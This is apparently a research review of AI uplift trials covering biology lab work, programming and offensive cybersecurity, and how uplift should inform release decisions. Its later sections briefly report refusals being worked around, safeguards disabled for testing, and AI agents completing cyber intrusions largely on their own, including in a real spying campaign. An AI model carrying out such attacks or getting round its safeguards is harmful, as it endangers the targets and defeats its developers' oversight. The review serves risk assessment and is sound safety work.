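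Weak elicitation is another possible explanation. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmark questions come from experts who use the right technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author of the trial, says the trial measured the combination of a model's ability and people's ability to use it, and that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well. Members of the public had similar trouble with medical chatbots in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

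The effects of poor prompts and poor models are hard to separate, because a better model can make up for a worse prompt. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models, which also no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. If this is right, novices could gain more from a newer model without getting better at using it. A lack of hands-on skill would still limit them, but the trial probably made that limit look stricter than it is.

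### What forecasters expected, and what they expect next

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
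|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual rates, mainly because they greatly overestimated what novices could do without AI. They expected AI to raise the rates by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double them. These differences between groups are uncertain because there were only 17 virologists.

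In the survey, the forecasters also estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, where "major" meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the result. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The change is small for such a surprising result, but reasonable given how few people completed the core tasks and how quickly the models were improving.

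Forecasters did expect the outbreak risk to be higher if AI helped novices more. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. In their view, a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore only about double the risk, presumably because laboratory skill is one of several obstacles.

After seeing the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of AI users would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that progress on benchmarks has been faster than most forecasters expected. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the prediction for that year remains untested.

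Tests of AI working alone offer some indirect evidence. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the older set of biology questions called LAB-Bench, gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked what to do next. The best agents, running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint was enough to show they had the relevant knowledge. An expert could supply such a hint, but a novice whose experiment has just failed probably could not. However, the criteria follow what each laboratory actually decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice.

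OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced another such test in November 2026, with 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. Everyday laboratory work includes failed experiments and ambiguous images, which are rare in benchmarks built from published figures. Like LabBench, the test measures how good the advice could be, but not whether a novice could carry it out.

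A novice might also avoid laboratory work altogether by designing an experiment with AI and having trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes this case, which has received little study. The physical difficulties that Active Site's participants faced would then largely disappear, and the large gains on computer-based tasks would become a better guide to the risk.

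## Task, user, tools or measurement: what explains the spread

Novices using models from mid-2025 answered biology questions about four times as accurately as people without AI, but they were not clearly better at laboratory work. The table lists these two results with the other main cases.

| Study and users | Task | Model period | Tools | Comparison | Outcome | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
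| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, support agents | Answering customers | 2020–21 | Suggested replies | Agents without the assistant | Problems solved per hour | 15% more |
| Noy and Zhang, professionals | Short writing tasks | 2022–23 | Chat | No AI | Time | 40% less |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants | Designing and marketing a shoe | 2023 | Chat | No AI | Graded quality | 32% higher |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants | Brand case built to defeat GPT-4 | 2023 | Chat | No AI | Correct answers | 19 points fewer |
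| Otis and colleagues, Kenyan business owners | Running a business | 2023 | Chat on WhatsApp | Written guide | Revenue and profit | No clear average effect |
| Peng and colleagues, developers | Writing a basic web server | 2022 | Autocomplete | No Copilot | Time | 56% less |
| Becker and colleagues, expert programmers | Changes to their own projects | Early 2025 | Code editor with agent | No AI | Time | 19% more |
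| METR, ten of the same programmers | Changes to their own projects | Late 2025 | Coding agents | No AI | Time | 18% less, unreliable |
| Demirer and colleagues, GitHub developers | Ordinary work | 2025–26 | Agents alongside a person | Similar developers a year earlier | Commits; releases | 109% more; 20% more |
| Bean and colleagues, UK public | Medical scenarios | 2024 | Chat | Usual sources | Naming a relevant condition | Less often |
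| Goh and colleagues, doctors | Diagnosing complex cases | 2023 | Chat | Usual references | Score | 2 points higher, not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues, novices | Biology questions | Mid-2025 | Several chatbots | Internet | Accuracy | About 4 times as high |
| Anthropic, PhD biologists | Writing a virology protocol | Early 2026 | Chat, safeguards removed | Internet | Points earned | 1.7 times as many |
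| Hong and colleagues, novices | Laboratory work | Mid-2025 | Several chatbots | Internet | Completing the core tasks | No clear effect |

Most of these rows differ in several columns at once, so the table alone can't show which column matters. Studies that change one thing and hold most of the rest fixed provide better evidence.

### Task: how far the AI is ahead of the person

The two consulting rows come close to isolating the effect of the task, because the people worked for the same firm and used the same model. GPT-4 raised quality on one task but led many of them to the wrong answer on the other, so a change of task alone can turn a gain into a loss.

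AI uplift also varies between tasks for the same worker. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* cites evidence that the same person gains more from AI on relatively rare tasks, where they have had less practice. Similarly, AI slowed METR's programmers most on work they knew well.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments across many tasks that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to MIT Sloan, the analysis covered 370 effects from 106 experiments. Most of the AI was older than today's chatbots. On average, people with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the person or the AI alone. Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI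 Teams Thrive and When They Don’t* reported that combinations often fell short on decisions but showed promise on creative work.

It would be easy to conclude that AI helps people most when they are already better than it is. But beating the better of the two is a different test from uplift, which compares people with AI to people without it. Suppose two tasks produce these scores:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Uplift | Compared with the better of the two |
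|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is stronger | 40 | 80 | 65 | +25 | −15 |
| Person is stronger | 70 | 50 | 75 | +5 | +5 |

The person gains far more on the task where the AI is stronger, even though the AI would have done better alone. Doctors using GPT-4 often did worse than GPT-4 would have done without them.

An October 2026 update found this pattern in newer studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find papers and extract results, and limited the search to generative AI. Across 1,955 effects from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

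Uplift was large when the AI alone was stronger than the person alone, and much smaller when the person was stronger. This difference was concentrated in decision tasks, where the AI was well ahead of people. On creative tasks, AI and people performed about equally. The type of task may therefore matter less in itself than how far the AI is ahead, though the data can't separate the two effects.

About 93% of the variation between the measured effects goes beyond what chance would produce, so no single average describes AI's effect on people. Separate regressions for each possible cause of this variation showed larger gains where people and AI handled different parts of a job, and smaller gains among crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. But these features overlap across experiments. If crowdworkers mostly did short decision tasks, for instance, the regressions could not separate the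 effect of the people from the effect of the tasks.

The average may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. The analysis also excludes preprints and technical reports, and so omits the trials that AI developers publish in system cards. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

The evidence that uplift depends on the task is strong. But an AI can far outperform a novice and do worse than an expert on the same question, so part of the apparent task effect depends on the user.

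### User: two skills, one of which can work either way

Skill at the task affects uplift in two opposing ways. A skilled person has fewer mistakes for the AI to correct, which lowers uplift. The same person may be better at recognising good advice and rejecting bad advice, which raises it. For questions with a right answer:

uplift = (1 − p) × r − p × h

Here p is the chance that the person would be right alone, r is the chance that the AI corrects them when they would have been wrong, and h is the chance that it misleads them when they would have been right. With invented but plausible numbers:

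| | p | r | h | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI usually right, novice | 20% | 50% | 10% | +38 points |
| AI usually right, expert | 80% | 70% | 5% | +10 points |
| AI often wrong, novice | 30% | 10% | 40% | −5 points |
| AI often wrong, expert | 60% | 30% | 5% | +9 points |

The expert handles the AI's advice better in both cases. When the AI is usually right, the novice still gains more, because the AI has much more to correct in the novice's work. This resembles the customer-support result, while the case where the AI is often wrong resembles the split among Kenyan business owners.

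It is less certain that task skill protects people from bad advice. Riedl and Weidmann estimated that people working with GPT-4o went from a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6% of questions, and people with the weaker Llama model on 12.3%. On questions people would have answered correctly alone, their ability made no difference to the risk of getting them wrong with AI. However, these were multiple-choice questions, and expertise may protect people more when they have to choose among two dozen pieces of business advice.

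Users also differ in how readily they follow the AI. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice with an explanation but could not reply to it. These people gained when the AI was right, but did worse than people working alone on every question it got wrong. On some tasks, they differed nearly as much in how far they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement. Someone who defers a lot will look like a skilled AI user when the AI is accurate and a poor one when it is not.

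In the chatbot data, by contrast, people improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann attribute this to the back-and-forth conversation. That is possible, but the two datasets also differ in their questions and AI systems.

Researchers can't randomly assign experience, so any difference between strong and weak users could have other causes. They can randomly assign training in AI use, but there is little evidence on its effect. Prompting advice had mixed effects among the consultants, and every doctor in the Pakistan trial received training, so that trial can't show what difference it made.

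Most experiments are also short. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the first meta-analysis, argues that researchers should build learning into their experiments and test its effect. Without this, a trial of people new to a tool can't show how much they would gain after using it for a year.

There is good evidence that uplift differs between users, and that skill with AI is partly separate from skill at the task. It is unknown how much of the spread between studies comes from either skill.

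### Tools: large effects on the model alone

A change in scaffolding can greatly change what the same model achieves. Clear examples come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the benchmark's official software. This software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long.

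OpenAI changed two settings. The software now kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The same model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI sells the service that provides these settings, but the organisation that runs the benchmark later found an even larger gap with a newer model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the standard setup, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, with one adapted to OpenAI's own memory features:

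| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

More reasoning improved the score greatly on the standard setup but hardly at all on the adapted one, where the score was already near its limit. Whether a study found that reasoning effort matters much would therefore have depended on the scaffolding.

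In November 2026, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% on the adapted setup and 49.8% on the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than both on the standard setup, at 81.2%, so the ranking of models can also depend on the scaffolding.

All of these scores come from AIs playing alone, so they don't measure uplift. A person playing alongside the model might have reminded it of what it had forgotten. Large differences between AIs can also shrink once people use them, as the gap between GPT-4o and Llama did in the data Riedl and Weidmann studied. Better scaffolding could matter more to users than to the model alone if it prompts for facts that a novice would not think to mention.

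Few studies of people using a model have varied its scaffolding. Everett and colleagues kept the same software and varied only whether the doctor or the AI answered first, which changed the doctors' scores by three points. The Fitbit trial compared several AI agents, but it measured the agents' diagnoses rather than what users decided to do.

*Human Tool* (2026) has a cleaner design. Both groups used GPT-4o with the same settings, interface, memory, time limit and number of turns. They differed only in whether the system could call on the person for help, as it would call a software tool.

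Field data are harder to interpret. Developers who adopted agents increased their commits about three times as much as those who adopted autocomplete. But agents came later and ran on better models, so the type of tool may account for only part of the difference.

### Measurement: different answers from the same data

The choice of outcome measure is the best-supported explanation, because researchers can change the measure without changing anything else. The GitHub study found a far larger gain in lines of code than in releases. In the laboratory trial, AI users completed all three core tasks less often than participants without AI, but did better on two of the individual tasks.

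The way researchers calculate the average matters too, though usually less, as with the estimates of 34%, 24% and 19% from METR's first trial.

**The control group** can change the result as much as the AI can. A weak baseline probably helps explain why the doctors in Pakistan gained so much more than those in the trial by Goh and colleagues. But the two trials also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the baseline.

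*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends dropping the label "human uplift study" for this reason. It suggests naming the AI system, the outcome, the participants and the comparison condition instead. For example, the claim "AI made novices four times as accurate" would specify which chatbots they used, that the questions were about biology, and that the comparison group had only the internet.

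Selection effects probably lowered the estimates in METR's second trial. They could raise estimates in other studies, because developers who choose to adopt an agent probably expect to benefit from it. It is often fairly clear which direction the bias runs, but not how large it is.

There is good evidence that **model date** matters when the task stays fixed. People did better with newer models on both Anthropic's biology planning exercise and METR's research task. Across the table, however, effects are not reliably larger with newer models. AI helped support agents in 2020 but slowed programmers in 2025, because those studies differed in much more than the date.

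### What another trial like METR's might find

The confidence interval around METR's slowdown, from 2% to 39% more time, allows for chance within that trial. It does not allow for the ways in which another trial of the same question would differ, such as other projects, other programmers or a different way of recording time. A reanalysis adds a between-study term to allow for this:

measured effect = average effect over all such trials + this trial's departure from it + chance

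It concludes that effects in repeated trials could plausibly range from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, even if the models stayed the same. The estimated probability that AI slows programmers down on average is between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions.

Most of that width does not come from METR's data. One trial contains no information about how much trials differ from each other, so the reanalysis has to borrow the typical difference from elsewhere. It uses collections of randomised trials in medicine and economics. A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this choice. METR's estimate is 0.174 on the log scale, with a standard error of 0.08. If τ is the standard deviation between trials, the range for the true effect in a new trial is roughly:

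0.174 ± 1.96 × √(0.08² + 2τ²)

The τ² counts twice because METR's trial may have departed from the average and the new trial may too.

| Assumed difference between trials | Plausible effect on time in a new trial |
|---|---|
| None (τ = 0) | +2% to +39% |
| Typical of the medical trials (τ = 0.22) | −37% to +123% |
| Typical of the economic trials (τ = 0.31) | −50% to +185% |

Every row uses the same METR data. The reanalysis produces wider ranges than those in the table because it also treats τ as uncertain. Its figures of −55% and +193% use the economic data, which come from only six meta-analyses. These figures describe the average effect over many trials. For a single new trial, the same model gives a range from 71% less time to about 350% more.

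The programming trials in this literature offer a crude check on whether the borrowed values are reasonable. Their time ratios are 0.44 for the web server, 0.79 at Google, 1.19 in METR's first trial, and 0.82 and 0.96 for the two groups in its second. The logarithms of these ratios have a standard deviation of 0.37, which is close to the economic value, though part of that spread is chance. The trials also used different tasks and models, so results from close copies of METR's design should vary less.

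The reanalysis barely changes the estimate for METR's own trial. The slowdown remains good evidence about those sixteen programmers and their projects in early 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about programmers in general. The opposite results of other trials do not contradict it.

### Why no study can yet divide up the spread

The evidence is strongest that uplift depends on the task, the outcome and the model generation, because studies have changed each of these while keeping much else the same. User skill clearly matters too, but it tends to vary along with the task and the baseline across studies. Scaffolding is proven to have a large effect on AI-alone scores, but its effect on uplift has been poorly measured.

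Percentages, such as how much of the spread comes from the user, would be hard to interpret, as the four invented cases of novices and experts show. Where the AI was usually right, uplift was 38 points for novices and 10 for experts. Where it was often wrong, uplift was −5 for novices and 9 for experts. If each case counts equally, the task accounts for 50% of the variation, the user for 5%, and the particular combination of the two for the remaining 45%. The user's share is small because novices gain much more on one task and experts gain more on the other, and these differences largely cancel out. In a study that included only the task where the AI was usually right, the user would account for all of the variation.

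Measuring how much users, tasks and tools each contribute to the real spread would require a trial that crosses these factors. Novices and experts would each do several kinds of task, with no AI, a plain chat window or an agent. The model and scoring would stay the same throughout. The trial would have to be large because, with groups of equal size, detecting whether the gap in uplift between novices and experts changes with the task takes about sixteen times the sample needed to detect an average effect of the same size. Having each person do several tasks would reduce the sample needed, because researchers could compare each person's results across tasks.

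No published trial appears to vary all three factors in this way. Bean and colleagues combined ten medical scenarios with three models, but did not compare experts with novices or one kind of software with another. The data that Riedl and Weidmann analysed come closest. They cover 396 questions and two randomly assigned models, and include how well each model did alone on every question.

Even in Riedl and Weidmann's study, each person used one model on one subject, through the same chat interface. Within those limits, the effects were mostly additive. Riedl and Weidmann checked whether question difficulty changed the gain from AI differently for different people and found no sign that it did. Their test would probably have detected all but small differences. If the same held for open-ended work, researchers could predict uplift for a new combination of person and task from separate measurements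 of each. The Kenyan trial gives some reason to doubt that it would, because owners who received similar advice did better or worse depending on which parts they followed.

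## Whose uplift matters for misuse

Uplift trials usually report an average across participants, but how much harm AI adds depends on a much smaller group, the people who want to cause harm and have some chance of succeeding. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason lessons from ordinary work may not carry over to misuse. Studies of ordinary work measure how much AI helps a typical user, whereas safety researchers need to know how much it could help a determined attacker.

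### How an average can hide most of the added harm

Suppose 1,000 people attempt the same kind of attack, and 50 of them have relevant training. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | People | Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Expected successes without AI | Expected successes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 950 | 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.95 | 1.33 |
| Trained people | 50 | 2% | 4% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
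| Everyone | 1,000 | 0.195% | 0.333% | 1.95 | 3.33 |

AI adds 1.38 expected successes. The trained people make up 5% of the attackers but account for 1.00 of these, or 72% of the increase. A trial of novices alone would correctly show that AI makes their success 1.4 times as likely, but anyone who used that result to judge the danger would miss most of the increase.

Recruiting a cross-section of all 1,000 attackers would not solve the problem if the researchers then averaged the individual ratios. That average would be 1.43, because nearly everyone is a novice, while the number of successes rises 1.71 times. To get the second figure, we have to weight each group's ratio by the successes it would have had without AI:

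(0.95 × 1.4 + 1.00 × 2) ÷ 1.95 = 1.71

The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If AI raised the novices' success rate to 0.21% instead of 0.14%, the novices would add roughly as many successes as the trained people. In the original example, if a trained person's attack did ten times as much damage as a novice's, trained people would account for 96% of the added damage. Nobody knows the real success rates, and a trial of a few hundred people is too small to measure rates this low.

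The number of attackers may also change. If AI encouraged twice as many novices to try, the expected number of successes would be 4.66, and novices would account for 63% of the increase. Uplift trials cannot measure this effect because researchers recruit people and ask them to attempt the task.

Ratios are also uninformative when nobody succeeds without AI, because any success with AI makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro, Song and their co-authors propose treating an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. The flag draws attention to people whom AI enables to do something for the first time. But a small control group with no successes does not prove that the task is impossible without AI. If none of 20 people succeed, the true success rate without AI could be as high as about 14%.

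### Gains that multiply across steps

A serious attack usually takes several steps, all of which have to work. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the project is the product of the chances at each step. If AI multiplies the chance of success at each of five steps by 1.3, it multiplies the chance of completing the project by 1.3⁵, or about 3.7. A study of any single step would measure only the 1.3-fold gain.

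The table shows how this changes under other assumptions. Again, the numbers are invented.

| Project with five steps | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises every step from 40% to 52% | 1.0% | 3.8% | 3.7 |
| AI raises four steps from 40% to 52%, and the fifth stays at 1% | 0.026% | 0.073% | 2.9 |
| AI raises four steps from 40% to 100%, and the fifth stays at 1% | 0.026% | 1% | 39 |
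| AI raises every step from 40% to 52%, with up to three tries at each | 30% | 56% | 1.9 |
| AI raises the average at every step from 40% to 52%, but one person in five is highly skilled | 12% | 21% | 1.7 |

A step that AI cannot help with caps the chance of success. In the third row, AI makes the other four steps certain, but the project still fails 99 times in 100. The ratio is very large all the same, so measured uplift can be large even when a bottleneck keeps an attack unlikely.

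If one step of a project is impossible, the whole project is impossible. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, point out that traditional formulas for cyber risk work the same way because they multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the risk zero. In their own work at Anthropic, they instead add up scores for different signs of danger, so that they notice someone who has built a working attack tool even if there is no known victim yet. That makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, but the total does not estimate the chance that an attack will succeed.

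The last two rows show why the gain at each step may not compound fully. Someone who can retry a failed step is more likely to complete it without AI, so AI can add less. The steps are also not independent if the same people tend to do well at all of them. In the last row, the skilled fifth of the group succeed at 90% of steps without AI and 100% with it, while the others go from 27.5% to 40%. AI still multiplies the average success rate at each step by 1.3, but nearly all the completed projects come from skilled people, who had little room to improve.

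The assumption of independence failed badly in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Multiplying the success rates on the three core tasks predicts that 1.2% of the internet group and 1.9% of the AI group would complete all three, a ratio of 1.6. In fact, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group did, so the predicted advantage for AI users did not appear. More people finished than predicted, presumably because the same few people tended to succeed at everything.

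Errors can also depend on each other. If a model gives someone a wrong plan at the start, good advice later may be useless. To estimate the uplift for a whole project, evaluators therefore need to have people attempt several steps in sequence, or at least to have a good estimate of how success at one step relates to success at the next.

### Do experts or novices matter more?

People who think uplift to experts matters more than uplift to novices often cite past attackers. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, put people with graduate degrees in charge of its biological weapons programme. The FBI concluded that a senior US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Someone with such training may lack only one piece of knowledge or one technique. They know what to ask a model and can often spot a wrong answer, so they may benefit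 from a new model well before a novice who needs help with everything. On this view, testing only novices gives a late warning, because trained people may have had useful help for years by the time novices succeed.

Some evidence supports this view. In OpenAI's early biology trial, the gains were larger for biologists with PhDs than for students, though they were not statistically significant. In a forecast to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations in the near term. It expected most other groups to adapt commercial and open-source models. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, later said that the ability to find and exploit software flaws at scale was growing because of AI use by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to the security news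 site The Record.

AI can also slow weaker users down. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, compared teams with and without AI. According to IT Brief New Zealand, AI sometimes helped weaker teams solve more challenges, but lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than similar teams without it. They often got stuck repeating approaches that did not work. Hack The Box also sells security training, so it has a commercial interest in finding that skill still matters.

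The main argument for focusing on novices is that there are far more of them than experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a large scale, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people. Among its 200,000 biology PhDs, the expected number would be 0.2. For the two groups to carry out the same number of successful attacks, a would-be attacker with a PhD would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as one without. Lack of skill has stopped nearly all would-be attackers without a PhD so far, and AI could remove that obstacle. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of four sets of biology questions, which suggests that AI can make up for at least some missing training.

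One can reply that 300 people with no chance of success add nothing to the risk. AI did not clearly improve novices' laboratory work, at least with mid-2025 models. The calculation also assumes that training and intent are unrelated, but a group that wants a weapon can recruit experts or train its own members. Those who worry about novices can answer that a laboratory result from 2025 is weak evidence about newer models, and that even a tiny success rate matters when so many people could try.

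These positions are more compatible than they seem. One mainly concerns who will benefit first, and the other who will eventually add the most risk. Many people fall between novices and specialists, such as science graduates who have never worked in the relevant specialism. They outnumber specialists and have less to learn than novices. No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists at the laboratory bench, so the biology evidence cannot show even who benefits first.

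### What cybersecurity trials found

These claims are easier to test in cybersecurity because people can attempt a complete attack on practice systems, and researchers can compare the results with evidence from real attacks.

In an early trial that Meta ran in 2024, 62 internal volunteers, some novices and some experts, each attempted cybersecurity challenges with and without the company's Llama 3 model. Vaccaro, Song and their co-authors list the result as not significant. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because much stronger models have since appeared.

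*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a larger trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three practice attacks, each made up of linked challenges. A randomly chosen half could use AI, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

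On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Novices therefore appear to have gained more, but the effects were generally not statistically significant. The speed comparison is also hard to interpret because it leaves out everyone who did not finish. If AI helped some slower people complete a challenge, their times would make AI look less helpful than it was.

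Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The trial therefore gives some evidence that novices gained more on an easy attack, but very little evidence about who would gain more on a harder one.

The novices' gains were largest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than an equal boost at every step. If so, multiplying the same gain across all the steps would overstate the effect on the whole attack. But a tool that gets people started could also increase the number who try, and as we saw in the invented example, that number can matter as much as their success rate.

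The models had their safeguards on, and half of the people with AI had at least one request refused. Of those, 40% had to follow up three or more times. A skilled attacker might have got around the refusals more easily or used a different model, so the trial may understate how much AI could help such a person.

### The same challenges, with an agent

RAND soon tried the same challenges with a coding agent instead of a chatbot. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each challenge in under an hour. The total cost was less than $20. People had been given eight hours, and even those with technical backgrounds had almost never solved the harder challenges. The researchers put no real cybersecurity knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process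 got stuck.

This result is much closer to an AI-alone score than to a measure of uplift, because researchers operated the agent and there was no new control group. A real novice might struggle to install the agent or fail to notice when it had stopped. One model also saved time and money by using progress that another model had left on the target system. Still, the gap between almost no successes and a complete set is too large for these problems to explain. It probably reflects both better models and better scaffolding, but RAND changed the two together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

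The practice systems had no active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need defenders who can detect an attack and respond, and note that AI may be helping defenders too. They conclude that unskilled people can probably exploit many systems that lack security updates, or will be able to very soon, which is a narrower claim than saying they could defeat a well-run organisation.

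### Faster and cheaper attacks, but not new ones

Reports of real attacks in late 2026 fit this narrower claim. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes attacks it had seen since September that used AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found attackers were faster, more persistent and able to work at greater scale for less money. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

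The agency said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but it also described "an uplift in capability". Both can be true if AI lets people carry out existing kinds of attack more often without introducing new ones. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success against each target and can afford to try 20 targets. The chance of at least one success is 18%. If AI cuts the cost of each attempt by 80%, the same budget covers 100 targets, and the chance rises to 63%. A trial that gave each participant one target would find no uplift, because the chance of success against each target is still 1%.

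It is unclear whether novices or experts were behind most of the increase. According to Martin, the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use the most prominent of these tools. The attacks are relatively easy to detect, so investigators may be seeing a disproportionate share of careless attackers. The number of attacks rose as the tools spread, but there is no comparison group to show how many would have happened without them.

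Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on the user's apparent threat, the model's contribution and the potential impact. Users' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, or about 8% of shared variation). The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

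This only weakly supports the view that skill matters less than it used to. The scores measure how worrying an account's activity was, not what the person could have done without AI. Better detection may explain some of the rise. The most skilled attackers may also have evaded detection, which would make skill look less important among the accounts that were detected.

The highest-scoring account belonged to a group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The group used about as many different techniques as many medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out much of the operation on its own. Guru and colleagues conclude that the ability to organise AI agents in this way, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. But building such software is itself a technical skill that most novices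 lack, so they can't organise agents this way until someone else makes the software easy to use.

### When agents do most of the work

If an agent can carry out an attack alone, anyone who can start it has at least the agent's chance of success. Suppose an agent gives all 1,000 attackers in the earlier example a 4% chance. The trained people gain nothing beyond what AI already gave them, but the novices go from 0.1% to 4%. Expected successes rise from 1.95 to 40, and novices account for 97% of the increase. The group whose uplift matters most can therefore switch from trained people to novices as AI improves, even if the attackers stay the same.

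Tests on simulated networks suggest that agents are moving in this direction quickly. AISI estimated that The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a small corporate network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a better-protected network without human help. AISI had not planted a way in, but both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

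AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary user of the public versions would probably get less help. A novice may have to rely on a weaker open model, while a skilled attacker may know how to get around the safeguards on a stronger model. Cheap open models reduce the skilled attacker's advantage, and the NCSC says attackers already use them.

Agents also still fail at the hardest work. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in widely used software but failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those at the highest level. On targets like these, an expert who can correct the agent or supply a missing idea may still gain much more than a novice. Experts may also direct several agents at once, as some METR staff did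 when programming.

User skill therefore probably still limits misuse, but in different parts of the job. When an agent can carry out each step, the user has less need to know how. Choosing a target, noticing the agent's mistakes and avoiding arrest may matter more. In biology, the novice or a hired laboratory also has to do the physical work.

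## Designing and reading an uplift trial for a release decision

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold. Many thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refer to uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and Anthropic's promise to identify whether its models "significantly help" people deploy such weapons. Gupta and colleagues compared several developers' policies and found that only Amazon explicitly asks whether a non-specialist could "reliably" produce and deploy such a weapon.

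### From a phrase to a number

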